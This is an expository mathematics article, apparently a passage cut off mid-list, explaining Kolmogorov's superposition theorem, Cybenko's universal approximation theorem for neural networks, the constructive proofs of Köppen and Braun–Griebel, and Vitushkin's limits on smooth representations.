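# Exact representation and approximation: what Kolmogorov's theorem and the universal approximation theorems guarantee for neural networks

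## What exact representation and approximation mean

The Kolmogorov superposition theorem and the universal approximation theorems are about building functions of many variables out of functions of one variable. Andrey Kolmogorov (1957), in *On the representation of continuous functions of many variables*, proved that a formula with a fixed number of one-variable functions, fed into one another and added, can equal any continuous function of several variables at every point. George Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that a very simple neural network can come as close as anyone likes to any continuous function, without in general equalling it. Kolmogorov was working on a problem that David Hilbert had posed in 1900, while Cybenko wanted to know what neural networks can compute. Papers on neural networks now cite both theorems, and Ismailov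 (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, collects a fair number that misstate one or the other.

### The target and the error

A target function f takes d numbers between 0 and 1 and returns one number. Its possible inputs form the d-dimensional unit cube, which is the interval from 0 to 1 when d = 1 and a square when d = 2. For a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale photograph, d = 784, with one dimension for the brightness of each pixel.

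The target function is continuous, which means that a small enough change in the input changes the output by as little as one likes. The cube includes its edges, so every continuous function on it has a largest and a smallest value. Without the edges, this can fail. For example, 1/x is continuous for every x above 0, but it grows without limit as x approaches 0, so no formula with bounded parts can stay near it.

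The uniform error of a formula for f is the largest gap between the formula and f at any point of the cube. It is a stricter measure than the average error. A formula that agrees with f everywhere except on a stretch of width 0.001, where it is off by 5, has an average error of only 0.005 but a uniform error of 5. A formula with uniform error zero agrees with f at every point and is called an exact representation of f.

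### Superpositions

A univariate function, such as squaring, sine or the logarithm, has one input. A superposition combines functions by feeding them into one another and adding the results. One example in Morris (2020), *Hilbert 13*, is sin(x + cos y), a function of two variables built from only sine, cosine and addition.

Products look harder, because multiplication is not addition. But squaring is a univariate function, and

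xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

For x = 0.3 and y = 0.5 the right-hand side is (0.64 − 0.09 − 0.25)/2 = 0.15, which equals xy. The identity holds exactly for all x and y, and it uses only squaring, addition and constant factors. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) uses just two squares, (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Morris uses logarithms, which turn products into sums, and first adds 1 to x and y because 0 has no logarithm. By repeating any of these methods, one can write every polynomial in several variables as an exact superposition.

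All of this algebra starts from a known formula for the target. Most continuous functions, such as the temperature at each point in a room, have no formula to rearrange, but Kolmogorov's theorem applies to them too.

### Coming close without being equal

No fraction equals the square root of 2, but fractions can come as close to it as we like. For example, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and 1.4142 (14/10, 141/100 and so on) miss it by about 0.014, 0.004, 0.0002 and 0.00001. Because fractions can approximate every real number this way, mathematicians call them dense in the real numbers. No fraction is the closest to the square root of 2, since a closer one always exists, but getting closer eventually requires a larger denominator.

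A family of functions is likewise dense if, for every target f and every permitted error ε (epsilon), it contains a member whose uniform error is below ε. Polynomials in one variable are an example. On the interval from 0 to 1, the polynomial 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 misses the exponential function by at most 0.052. Adding x⁴/24 brings the error down to 0.010, and adding x⁵/120 brings it down to 0.0016. No polynomial equals the exponential, because differentiating a polynomial enough times gives zero, while the exponential is its own derivative. By Weierstrass's approximation theorem, polynomials can approximate every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval to within any permitted error. *Two fixed functions can approximate any continuous function* (Ismailov, 2026) relies on this theorem.

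Density depends on having no limit on size. The best polynomial approximation to the exponential of degree at most 2 has an error of about 0.009, and reducing that error requires a higher degree.

The difference between dense and equal lies in the order of "for every ε" and "there is a fraction." For every ε > 0 there is a fraction within ε of the square root of 2, and the fraction may change with ε. But there is no single fraction that is within ε of the square root of 2 for every ε > 0, because the only number that close is the square root of 2 itself, which is not a fraction.

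### Networks with a hidden layer

The neural network in Cybenko's theorem has N units side by side. Each unit multiplies the d inputs by its own weights, adds them up, adds a constant, and applies a fixed univariate function σ, the activation function, to the total. The network's output is a weighted sum of what the units produce:

c₁ σ(w₁·x + b₁) + c₂ σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + c_N σ(w_N·x + b_N).

Here w₁·x stands for the first unit's weighted sum of the inputs. The units form a layer called hidden because it sits between the input and the output, and N is its width. Each unit has d + 2 adjustable numbers, so a network with two inputs and ten units has forty. Passing the results of one hidden layer into another, with the same activation function, gives a deeper network. Networks of this kind, with one hidden layer or many, are called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs.

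Common activation functions are the ReLU, max(0, t), and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A function is sigmoidal if it tends to 0 as t goes to −∞ and to 1 as t goes to +∞. The activation function cannot be a straight line, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so the network would be unable to produce any function with a bend in it.

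A network like this is a superposition whose only nonlinear part is a single univariate function. Cybenko thought that demanding exact equality from it was "asking for too much". For example, a finite sum of logistic functions is differentiable everywhere, but the target |x − 0.5| has a corner at 0.5, so no finite number of logistic units can equal it exactly.

### A staircase of ten units

A step unit's activation function is 0 for negative totals and 1 from zero upwards. With one input (d = 1), the unit is off to the left of a threshold and on from the threshold onwards.

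Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant C, meaning that moving x by some distance moves f(x) by at most C times that distance. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, build the network as follows:

1. Place N thresholds at 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to (N − 1)/N.
2. Give the first unit the output weight f(0).
3. Give every later unit an output weight equal to the change in f since the previous threshold.

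The sum of the units is a step function that equals f at each threshold and stays constant until the next. Between thresholds, x changes by at most 1/N, so f differs from the step function by at most C/N. Taking N = C/ε, rounded up, therefore keeps the error within ε.

For C = 1 and ε = 0.1 this gives ten units, with thresholds at 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. Let the target be |x − 0.5|. The first output weight is 0.5, the next five are −0.1 each, and the last four are +0.1 each. At x = 0.37 the units with thresholds 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are on, so the network returns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The true value is 0.13, so the error is 0.07, within the permitted 0.1.

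Five units would be enough if each stair were set to the value of f at the middle of its stretch rather than at the left end, because this halves the error. But the target f(x) = x takes every value from 0 to 1, and each stair can be within ε of only a 2ε-long range of values. A staircase therefore still needs at least 1/(2ε) stairs, and halving the permitted error doubles that minimum.

Of these staircases, only the constant ones are continuous. Step networks can therefore approximate every continuous target on the interval to within any ε, but they can exactly represent only the constant ones. Step units are less artificial than they look because, as Halverson points out, a sigmoid unit with very large weights is nearly a step.

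The obvious extension to more inputs cuts the cube into small cells and treats f as constant on each. With cells of side 0.1, a square has 100 cells and a ten-dimensional cube has ten billion. This exponential growth with d is called the curse of dimensionality. Another problem is that for d = 2, the step in a single unit runs along a straight line across the whole square, so it does not mark off a cell. Cybenko avoided this second problem with an argument from functional analysis that does not construct the network.

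### Who chooses what, and when

With these terms each theorem fits into one sentence.

Kolmogorov's theorem guarantees that, for d of at least 2, every continuous function f on the d-dimensional unit cube equals a sum of 2d + 1 terms. Each term is a continuous function of one variable, called an outer function, applied to a sum of d inner functions, which are also continuous functions of one variable, one for each input. The outer functions depend on f, but for a given d the same d(2d + 1) inner functions work for every f.

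By Cybenko's theorem, for every continuous sigmoidal activation function, every continuous function f on the unit cube and every ε > 0, some network with one hidden layer and that activation function differs from f by less than ε at every point of the cube.

For two inputs, Kolmogorov's formula is

f(x, y) = Φ₁(φ₁₁(x) + φ₁₂(y)) + … + Φ₅(φ₅₁(x) + φ₅₂(y)),

with ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. For ten inputs there are 210 inner and 21 outer functions.

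Most of the strength of Kolmogorov's theorem comes from the order in which the functions are chosen. The inner functions depend only on d, so the same ones work for every continuous function f. The outer functions are then chosen for the particular f so that the formula equals it. By contrast, whoever wrote the identity for xy already knew the target and could choose squares to suit it. The theorem would be much weaker if the inner functions could change with f.

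Cybenko's theorem fixes the activation function and uses a single hidden layer. The number of hidden units N and the weights depend on both the target function and the error tolerance ε, so a smaller ε may require a larger network with new weights.

| | Kolmogorov | Cybenko |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every target | the number of functions; the inner functions | the activation function; the single hidden layer |
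| Depends on f | the 2d + 1 outer functions | – |
| Depends on f and ε | – | the number of units N; all the weights |
| Uniform error | zero | below ε |

Cybenko's theorem allows N to grow as ε shrinks but does not prove that it must. Ismailov's note on misinterpretations is useful here because many papers confuse the two claims. The proof that N must grow is separate and requires d ≥ 2. It shows that for any continuous activation function and any limit on N, some continuous function cannot be approximated to arbitrary accuracy by networks with one hidden layer within that limit. This fails for d = 1, where one hidden unit is enough with certain specially built activation functions.

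A single hidden layer cannot give Kolmogorov's result, even if each unit has its own activation function. Such a layer computes a sum of ridge functions, where a ridge function is any univariate function of one weighted sum of the inputs. Some functions can be written this way, such as xy with Halverson's two squares. But Schmidt-Hieber (2020) notes in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* that continuous functions in general cannot, so Kolmogorov's result requires nesting outer functions around inner ones.

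For two inputs, Kolmogorov's representation uses fifteen functions, while a ten-unit network has forty numbers. This comparison is misleading because each outer function is a curve with values at infinitely many points, and these curves must contain everything specific to the target. Cybenko's network has only its weights to hold the same information, and Cybenko's theorem doesn't specify how many it needs or how to find them.

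## Kolmogorov's theorem of 1957 and how its proof works

### Hilbert's thirteenth problem

Kolmogorov's theorem came out of a question about equations of degree seven. William Rowan Hamilton showed in 1836 that arithmetic and the taking of roots reduce every such equation to the form

x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0,

so the solution x depends on three numbers, a, b and c. Similar reductions leave one coefficient for degree five and two for degree six, which makes seven the first degree where functions of two variables might not be enough. Hilbert conjectured in 1900 that they are not, and that no superposition of continuous functions of two variables gives x. He came to the question from nomograms, the charts with which engineers of the time calculated functions of several variables by combining functions of two.

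Kolmogorov showed in 1956 that every continuous function of more than three variables can be built from continuous functions of three variables. In 1957 his nineteen-year-old student Vladimir Arnold reduced the three variables to two, which, as Mukherjee and Talukdar recount, disproved Hilbert's conjecture. Kolmogorov's own paper, in the next issue of the same journal, showed that addition is the only function of two variables needed.

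Hilbert also asked about algebraic functions, which solve polynomial equations, as √a solves x² = a. Kolmogorov's one-variable functions are continuous but not algebraic, so his theorem does not settle this version of the problem. Arnold returned to it with Goro Shimura in 1976, and it was still open in spring 2026.

### The formula and its shorter forms

For d inputs, with d at least 2, the formula is

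f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σ Φ_q( φ_q1(x₁) + φ_q2(x₂) + … + φ_qd(x_d) ), with q running from 1 to 2d + 1.

The sum inside the brackets is called the q-th inner sum. The formula uses (d + 1)(2d + 1) inner and outer functions in total, which is 15 for two inputs and 231 for ten.

Braun and Griebel mention a geometric interpretation in *On a constructive proof of Kolmogorov’s superposition theorem*. With two inputs, each point of the square has five inner sums, which serve as its coordinates in five-dimensional space. Different points of the square have different coordinates, so the square becomes a curled-up surface that nowhere touches itself. Every continuous function on that surface is a sum of five functions, each of which depends on only one coordinate.

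George Lorentz showed in 1962 that one outer function is enough. Adding a different constant to each inner sum puts the five sums on separate stretches of the number line, so a single function can behave like Φ₁ on the first stretch, like Φ₂ on the second, and so on. Jean-Pierre Kahane proved a version in which the inner functions for the different inputs are also constant multiples of one another, which leaves 2d + 1 inner functions.

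David Sprecher went furthest, in 1965. Nakamura, Mines and Kreinovich, in *Guaranteed Intervals for Kolmogorov’s Theorem (and Their Possible Relation to Neural Networks)*, write out Sprecher's formula, which is, with q now running from 0 to 2d,

f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σ Φ( λψ(x₁ + aq) + λ²ψ(x₂ + aq) + … + λ^d ψ(x_d + aq) + q ).

The constants λ and a don't depend on f. The inner functions all use one increasing function ψ, which works for every number of inputs up to a limit chosen in advance. The "+ q" at the end comes from Lorentz.

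| Form | Outer functions | Inner functions | Total for d = 2 | Total for d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov | 2d + 1 | d(2d + 1) | 15 | 231 |
| Lorentz | 1 | d(2d + 1) | 11 | 211 |
| Kahane | 1 | 2d + 1 | 6 | 22 |
| Sprecher | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Lorentz's single outer function simplifies the formula less than it seems to, because it is the original five placed side by side and contains just as much information about f. The number of terms in the sum stays at 2d + 1 throughout. Yaki Sternfeld proved in 1985 that this number cannot be reduced for d ≥ 2 if the same inner functions must be used for every target function.

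In 1965, Phillip Ostrand extended the theorem from the cube to more general finite-dimensional spaces. Ismailov has shown that the inner functions used to represent every continuous function can also be used to represent discontinuous ones, though the outer functions are then generally discontinuous too.

### Five overlapping grids

The proof is easiest to follow with two inputs and an explicit inner function. Mario Köppen defined the inner function used here, and Braun and Griebel proved that it works.

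The first grid divides the square into cells of side 0.1. Each cell has a box of side 8/90, about 0.089, in its lower left corner, and the rest of the cell is empty. The empty parts form vertical and horizontal gaps 1/90 wide, and the boxes cover 79 percent of the square. The second grid is the same pattern moved 1/90 to the left and 1/90 down. The third, fourth and fifth grids are moved by 2/90, 3/90 and 4/90 in the same directions, with extra boxes along the edges where the pattern would otherwise run out.

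Each strip is as wide as one move, so the vertical strips of the five grids never overlap, and neither do the horizontal strips. A point's x-coordinate therefore lies in a vertical strip of at most one grid, and its y-coordinate in a horizontal strip of at most one grid. At least three of the five grids must then have a box that contains the point. For example, the point (0.37, 0.55) lies in a vertical strip of the third grid and a horizontal strip of the fifth, and the first, second and fourth grids each have a box around it.

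With d inputs, the same counting argument gives 2d + 1 grids. At most d of them miss any given point, so at least d + 1 cover it.

The proof will need smaller boxes later, and the same moves work for them. A move of 1/90 is 0.0111…, or one whole cell of side 0.01 plus a ninth of a cell. So at side 0.01 the five grids again differ by ninths of a cell, and the same holds at 0.001 and every finer scale.

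### An address for every box

An outer function's only input is the inner sum, so it can take different values on two boxes only if their inner sums differ. The inner functions must therefore be chosen so that each box's sums fall in a separate interval of the number line, which identifies the box.

Köppen's ψ does this by spreading out the decimal digits of its input. For functions of two inputs, the first digit stays where it is, the second moves to the third decimal place, the third to the seventh and the fourth to the fifteenth. So ψ(0.3) = 0.3, ψ(0.37) = 0.307 and ψ(0.372) = 0.3070002. When a digit after the first is 9, ψ instead takes roughly the average of the values on either side, so ψ(0.39) is about 0.35. This makes ψ nearly flat across a box and steep in a gap. It rises by 0.008 as x crosses the box from 0.3 to about 0.389, then by 0.092 in the short gap from there to 0.4. The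 pattern repeats inside each box at ever smaller scales, which is why ψ is continuous and increasing but very rough.

The inner sum for the first grid is ψ(x) + λψ(y), with λ = 0.1010001…, a decimal that has a 1 in the first, third, seventh and fifteenth places and so on. Without λ, the boxes with corners (0.3, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3) would both get intervals starting at 0.8. With λ, the box at (0.3, 0.5) gets the addresses from 0.3505 to 0.3593, and the box above it starts at 0.3606. All the boxes of the grid get separate intervals, and Braun and Griebel prove that this also holds at every finer scale. The other grids use the same ψ and λ, but first add 1/90, 2/90, 3/90 or 4/90 to both inputs.

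Any irrational λ also keeps the addresses apart if the inner function takes a different rational value on each stretch of the axis. If two different boxes had the same address, then r + λs would equal r′ + λs′ for rational r, s, r′ and s′, which would make λ rational. Bar-Natan (2002), in *Kolmogorov’s Solution of Hilbert’s 13th Problem*, begins a guided version of the proof from here. The first stage is to show that, for any irrational λ > 0, a single inner sum and a single outer function can match f to within ε on at least 98 percent of the square. With boxes like those above, this would require shrinking the gaps to about 1 percent of a cell's width. In the next stage, the same inner function has to work for every f and every ε.

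The proof uses the other four grids to handle points in the gaps, because making the gaps thinner is not enough. The gaps never vanish, since a continuous outer function needs an interval in which to change from one value to the next, and the uniform error is the largest error at any point, however small the region around it.

### One round

The construction so far does not depend on f. We now choose a scale at which f barely changes across any box. For each grid, we define an outer function that equals one third of f's value at a box's corner on all of that box's addresses, and we interpolate linearly between the addresses of neighbouring boxes. Where a point lies in boxes from exactly three grids, the contributions of those grids add up to almost exactly the value of f at that point.

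The grids that miss the point also contribute. In a gap ψ climbs steeply, so the inner sum passes through the addresses of other boxes. Between the box at (0.3, 0.5) and its right-hand neighbour at (0.4, 0.5), for example, it passes through all the addresses from the box at (0.3, 0.6) to the box at (0.4, 0.4). The outer function therefore returns a third of the values that f takes in other parts of the square. These values are unrelated to the point, but none is larger in absolute value than a third of the maximum of |f|.

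Suppose that this largest value is 1 and that f is 0.9 at some point.

- If two grids miss the point, the other three supply 0.9 and the strays add anything from −2/3 to 2/3.
- If one grid misses it, the other four supply 1.2 and the stray adds up to 1/3 either way, so the error is at most about 0.63.
- If no grid misses it, the five supply 1.5, which is 0.6 too much.

In every case the error is at most two thirds of the largest value of |f|, plus a small term for how much f varies within a box. For d inputs, the outer functions take the value f/(d + 1) on the boxes, and the error is at most about d/(d + 1) times the largest value of |f|.

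Braun and Griebel divide by 2d + 1 instead, which is simpler to analyse but converges more slowly. For two inputs, it guarantees only that each round reduces the error to four fifths of its previous size. They also allow extra grids. With base 10 and two inputs, there is room for nine grids, which lowers the guaranteed factor to about 4/9 per round but requires nine outer functions instead of five.

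The argument needs at least five grids, because the grids that catch a point must always outnumber those that miss it. With four, two might miss a point, and their contributions could completely cancel the two correct ones, so a round might not reduce the error.

### Repeating until nothing is left

A single round leaves an error of up to two thirds. The remainder, f minus the first round's sum, is itself a continuous function on the square, so the second round can approximate it, using smaller boxes and the same ψ, and add its results to the same five outer functions.

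If the boxes in each round are small enough that the current target varies by at most 0.8 percent of its largest value within a box, each round leaves at most 0.68 of the error. Twelve rounds then bring the error below 1 percent of the largest value of |f|, since 0.68¹² is about 0.0098. With the four-fifths guarantee, it takes 21 rounds. With ten inputs, each round leaves up to about ten elevenths of the error, and the same accuracy takes about 49 rounds.

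For the target xy, the first round already needs cells of side 0.001 to meet the 0.8 percent condition, so each grid has about a million boxes. Stray values in the first round's gaps then make the remainder rise and fall there, so the second round generally needs boxes much smaller than those gaps.

After any finite number of rounds, the five outer functions give only an approximation. The representation becomes exact only in the limit, where each outer function is the sum of infinitely many corrections. If |f| is at most 1, the first correction is at most 1/3 in absolute value and each later bound is 0.68 times the one before, so the corrections add up to at most about 1.04. Because the bounds shrink this fast, each sum converges to a continuous function of one variable. The error that remains is smaller than every positive number, so it is zero.

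In a sense, the proof is also an approximation scheme. The staircase of step units needed more units for better accuracy, but here all the corrections go into the same five outer functions. Those functions take on ever finer detail while the total number of parts stays at fifteen.

### Inner functions without a construction

Torbjörn Hedberg and Kahane found a proof of Lorentz's form of the theorem that needs no explicit ψ. For a given target function, a set of inner functions is called good if some outer function can remove a fixed share of the target in one round. A good set stays good under small enough changes. Flattening any set of continuous inner functions slightly on the intervals of fine enough grids gives a good set as close to the original as desired. In topological terms, the good sets for this target form an open and dense collection.

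The last step uses the Baire category theorem, which implies that in a space like this one, the intersection of countably many open dense sets is still dense. Countably many targets are enough, because polynomials with rational coefficients come arbitrarily close to every continuous function. So there are inner functions that work for all targets, and they exist arbitrarily close to any given inner functions. However, the argument gives no way to write any of them down.

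### How far the functions can be computed

Even the more concrete early proofs could not be run as programs. Sprecher's 1965 definition of ψ involves, for each x, all the infinite sequences of shrinking intervals that contain x, and no computer can go through them all. In 1996 and 1997 Sprecher published an algorithm with an explicit ψ and the rounds described above. The convergence argument needs ψ to be continuous and increasing, but with two inputs and decimal digits, Sprecher's ψ falls from 0.55175 at 0.58999 to 0.55 at 0.59. Köppen noticed the problem in 2002 and proposed the corrected function, claiming without proof that it was continuous. Braun and Griebel proved in 2009 that it is continuous and that the rounds converge.

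Their algorithm can reach any accuracy but needs a lot of computation. The number of rounds doesn't depend on f, but the number of boxes does, and it also grows exponentially with d. For ten inputs the construction requires a base of at least 22 instead of 10, so even the coarsest grid has at least 22¹⁰ boxes, about 27 trillion. Braun and Griebel call the algorithm "highly inefficient in higher dimensions". Although the exact formula for ten inputs uses only 231 functions, computing them this way does not avoid the curse of dimensionality.

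Precision is another obstacle. *Formalizing a Lipschitz continuous version of Kolmogorov's superposition theorem*, an unfinished project, lists two constructions that people have implemented in software and describes both as unworkable in ordinary computer arithmetic because the functions are so rough. Standard double-precision numbers hold about 16 decimal digits, but under the digit rule for two inputs, ψ moves the fifth digit of x to the 31st place, so the computer loses it. For ten inputs, in base 22, ψ moves the second digit to the 11th place and the third to the 111th.

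In 1993, Nakamura and colleagues proved that a program can in principle compute ψ, and can compute the outer function from f. Here, computing a number means producing, for every k, a fraction within 2^(−k) of it. The number of functions stays the same whatever the accuracy, whereas the approximate version that Věra Kůrková had derived from Kolmogorov's proof needs more units as the allowed error ε shrinks.

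The main difficulty in computing ψ is that no program can always decide whether one computable number is less than or equal to another, so it cannot simply check which interval contains x. Nakamura and colleagues use a weaker test. Given a < b, a program can always establish either that x < b or that x > a. Applying this test to one interval after another places x between the start of one interval and the end of the next. Because ψ is increasing, this also bounds ψ(x), and the program repeats the procedure with finer intervals until the bounds are close enough. Nakamura and colleagues describe the resulting algorithms as "very complicated and not yet ready for practical usage".

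Braun and Griebel cite the paper by Nakamura and colleagues but still call their own proof, to their knowledge, the first correct constructive one. This claim is hard to reconcile fully with the earlier paper. Part of the explanation may be that Nakamura and colleagues made Sprecher's 1965 proof computable step by step, while Braun and Griebel repaired the explicit algorithm of the 1990s and bounded the error after each round.

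Because the proof went wrong in such a small detail, a machine check would be welcome. Lean is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. Morrison's *Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem (non-universal Lorentz form)* states a version of the theorem in Lean as a challenge for others to prove, and in June 2026 its entry was still marked "Not yet solved". That version has one outer function and lets the inner functions depend on f, so it leaves out the most striking part of Kolmogorov's result, but it would still be enough to refute Hilbert's conjecture about continuous functions. The unfinished project on the Lipschitz version also uses Lean and has a more ambitious goal, to prove the theorem with Lipschitz inner functions that work for every target function. The part on the outer functions is the least complete.

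## Why the functions in an exact representation cannot be smooth

Köppen's ψ is too rough for ordinary computer arithmetic. In 1954, three years before Kolmogorov published his formula, Anatoli Vitushkin found a limit on whether smoother functions could do the same job.

### Smoothness divided by the number of variables

Vitushkin compared classes of functions by the ratio s/d, where s is the smoothness of the functions (the number of continuous derivatives they have) and d is the number of variables. He proved that when two classes have different ratios, the class with the lower ratio contains functions that no finite superposition of functions from the other class can equal, however long or deeply nested it is.

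The ratio is 1/3 for functions of three variables with one continuous derivative and 1/2 for such functions of two variables. So some continuously differentiable functions of three variables are not superpositions of continuously differentiable functions of two. Feng and Gartside (2009), in *On Hilbert's 13th Problem*, remark that Hilbert expected a result in this direction. Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, trace Hilbert's mistake to his definition of complexity, which counted only variables and ignored smoothness.

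The theorem does not rule out a representation when the functions being represented have the larger ratio. For example, functions of three variables with six derivatives have the ratio 2, and functions of one variable with one derivative have the ratio 1, so the theorem leaves open whether the second class can represent the first.

### Counting bits

The metric entropy of a class of functions is the smallest number of bits that can describe any function in the class to within a uniform error of ε. For functions of d variables whose derivatives up to order s stay below a fixed bound, it is about ε^(−d/s), ignoring constant factors.

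Fewer bits are not enough. Suppose we divide the cube into cells of side h and put either a small bump or nothing in each cell. With s = 1, a bump can only be about h high, because its slope is limited. With s = 2 the limit is about h², and in general it is about h^s. If we choose h so that the bumps are slightly higher than 2ε, then h is about ε^(1/s). Two functions that differ in even one cell are then more than 2ε apart, so no single description is within ε of both. The cube has about ε^(−d/s) cells, and each can be filled or empty independently, so the description needs at least about ε^(−d/s) bits.

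About that many bits are also enough. On a cell of this size, a polynomial of degree s − 1 matches the function to within about ε. The polynomial has a fixed number of coefficients, so each cell takes a fixed number of bits if the description records only how the coefficients change from one cell to the next.

With s = 1 and ε = 0.01, functions of one, two and three variables need about 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 bits.

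In a superposition of 1,000 functions of two variables, each with slopes below a fixed bound, small errors in the parts grow by at most a constant factor, so about 1,000 × ε^(−2) bits describe the whole formula to within ε. At ε = 0.01 this is ten million bits, more than the million needed for functions of three variables with bounded slopes. At ε = 0.0001 it is 10¹¹, while the functions of three variables need 10¹². For any fixed number of parts, ε^(−3) exceeds the formula's bit count once ε is small enough, and there are then too few distinct formulas to match every such function of three variables.

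This count uses one bound on the slopes for all targets, whereas Vitushkin's theorem lets the bound depend on the target. The Baire category theorem, which Hedberg and Kahane also used in their existence proof, extends the argument to that case. For each way of wiring a formula and each whole number B, the targets that the formula can reach with slopes up to B form a closed set that contains no neighbourhood of any target. A finite formula can be wired in only countably many ways, so there are countably many such sets, and they cannot fill the class.

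Vitushkin gave the original proof, and Kolmogorov later found the one that compares entropies (Ablayev and Ablayeva, 2010, *A Communication Approach to the Superposition Problem*). Another proof interpolates functions at sparse points (Marchenkov, 2013, *Interpolation and Superpositions of Multivariate Continuous Functions*).

This is consistent with Kolmogorov's theorem, because a continuous function can be arbitrarily steep. There is therefore no limit to how many bits one such function can encode at a given accuracy.

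### Fixed smooth inner functions

Counting bits cannot explain everything, because very smooth targets need few bits. Analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series near every point, need fewer than any power of 1/ε. Yet Vitushkin (1964), in *A proof of the existence of analytic functions of several variables*, showed that some of them are not linear superpositions of continuously differentiable functions of fewer variables. A linear superposition for two inputs has the form

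p₁(x, y) g₁(q₁(x, y)) + … + p_m(x, y) g_m(q_m(x, y)).

The number of terms m and the functions p and q are the same for every target, and only the univariate functions g can depend on it. Kolmogorov's formula is the case where every p is 1 and each q is an inner sum.

Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin proved a stronger result in the 1960s. Lin and Pinkus (2021), in *Approximation of Multivariate Functions*, state for two inputs that if the q are continuously differentiable and the p are continuous, the functions the formula can represent are nowhere dense among the continuous functions on the square. So there are continuous functions that the formula cannot even approximate, whatever continuous g one chooses.

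The simplest example is approximating xy on the unit square by a sum g₁(x) + g₂(y). Adding the sum's values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and subtracting its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1) always gives 0, because every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The same calculation for xy gives 1. The errors at the four corners must make up this difference, so at least one is 1/4 or more in size. The best choice, x/2 + y/2 − 1/4, has a largest error of exactly 1/4.

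A third inner function, x + y, makes xy reachable through the identity with three squares. But x²y is still out of reach. Go around the hexagon with corners

(0, 0.5), (0, 1), (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5), (1, 0), (0.5, 0)

and alternately add and subtract the values. Any function of x, of y or of x + y gives 0, while x²y gives −0.25. One of the six errors is therefore at least 1/24, or about 0.04. Adding more weighted sums of x and y only moves the problem to larger patterns and polynomials of higher degree. Lin and Pinkus note that no finite set of fixed weighted sums gives density.

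Curved inner functions are harder to handle. Close up, a continuously differentiable function looks like a weighted sum of its inputs, and its level curves, on which it is constant, look like parallel lines. But g can change sharply from one level curve to the next, so near-cancellation on a pattern of points is not enough for a proof. Kaufman's *Linear superposition of smooth functions* (1974) gives a short proof that some continuous function has no such representation, mainly using the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma, which implies that rapid oscillations average out to almost zero.

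The lemma applies roughly as follows. In a small region where the level curves of every q are nearly straight, let the target be a fine ripple whose crests cut across all of them. Along any level curve of q, g(q) is constant, while the ripple rises and falls many times and averages almost zero. Each term therefore has almost no correlation with the ripple, and the finer the ripple, the larger the functions g must be to produce it. But if the formula could represent every continuous function, then by Banach's open mapping theorem the functions g could always be chosen no larger than a fixed multiple of the target. Fine enough ripples violate that bound, so the formula cannot represent every continuous function.

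The claim that the reachable functions are nowhere dense is stronger than this. Sums and multiples of reachable functions are also reachable, so the reachable functions resemble a plane in three-dimensional space. If some target f₀ is at least 0.1 away from all of them, then adding 0.01 f₀ to any reachable function gives one that is at least 0.001 away from all of them. Smaller multiples of f₀ work the same way, so every reachable function has functions arbitrarily close to it that the formula cannot approximate.

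Using a more forgiving error measure or outer functions with more inputs does not help. Fridman (1972), in *A nowhere dense space of linear superpositions of functions of several variables*, considered functions on the three-dimensional cube built from continuous functions of two variables and a finite number of fixed inner maps with two continuous derivatives. These functions are still nowhere dense when the error is the root-mean-square over the cube instead of the largest gap.

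### What has to change with the permitted error

Smooth parts can therefore approximate every continuous function only if the inner functions change as ε shrinks, or if their number grows.

The number of functions can stay fixed as the error shrinks. Weierstrass's theorem lets us replace each of Kolmogorov's fifteen functions for two inputs with a polynomial close enough to it that the whole formula has an error below ε. All fifteen functions are then smooth. As ε shrinks, the polynomials must follow the rough originals more closely, and their slopes grow without limit.

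Alternatively, each part can stay simple while the number of parts grows. Lin and Pinkus describe sums of functions that each depend only on the distance from a chosen centre in the plane. By the theorem of Vitushkin and Henkin, these sums are not dense if the centres are a fixed finite set. They are dense if the sums may use any finite number of centres from an ellipse. Centres on a straight line are not enough, because every such sum takes equal values at points that mirror each other across the line.

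Song, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C^2-Smoothness*, keep Kolmogorov's structure but change the number and shape of its functions. Their formula with N terms approximates Lipschitz targets with an error of order 1/N, and all its functions have two continuous derivatives. As N grows, the inner functions approach a straight line, but their small bends become sharper. In the settings they plot, the second derivative reaches about 590 for 100 terms and grows roughly in proportion to N.

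Igelnik and Parikh had claimed a better result, an error of order 1/N with all derivatives up to the fourth bounded independently of N. Song and colleagues reply that the derivatives in the narrow gaps grow with powers of N, so the bound cannot hold. Counting bits leads to the same conclusion. With N = 1/ε terms, each function has to be accurate to about ε/N = ε². With four bounded derivatives, this takes about (ε²)^(−1/4) = ε^(−1/2) bits per function, or ε^(−3/2) in total. At ε = 0.01 that is 1,000 bits, fewer than the 10,000 that Lipschitz targets of two variables need.

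### How smooth the inner functions can be

Buma Fridman proved in 1967 that the inner functions in Kolmogorov's exact formula can be Lipschitz with constant 1, meaning they never change by more than their input does. Sprecher showed in 1972 that a single Lipschitz function ψ is enough. By comparison, Song and colleagues give a Hölder exponent of ln 2/ln γ for the explicit ψ of the digit construction, where γ is the base of the digits. The exponent is about 0.30 for two inputs in base 10 and 0.22 for ten inputs in base 22.

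Vitushkin and Henkin rule out only functions whose derivative exists everywhere and is continuous. Their theorem is compatible with Fridman's because a Lipschitz function can have corners, as |x − 0.5| does, but the gap between the two results is very small.

Kolmogorov's inner functions are limits of staircases. Feng and Gartside build them with prime numbers, which makes it easy to see how the addresses stay apart:

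1. Divide the x-axis and the y-axis into a few short intervals separated by gaps. Let the inner function for x take a different multiple of 1/7 on each interval, and the one for y a different multiple of 1/11. Join the steps by straight lines across the gaps.
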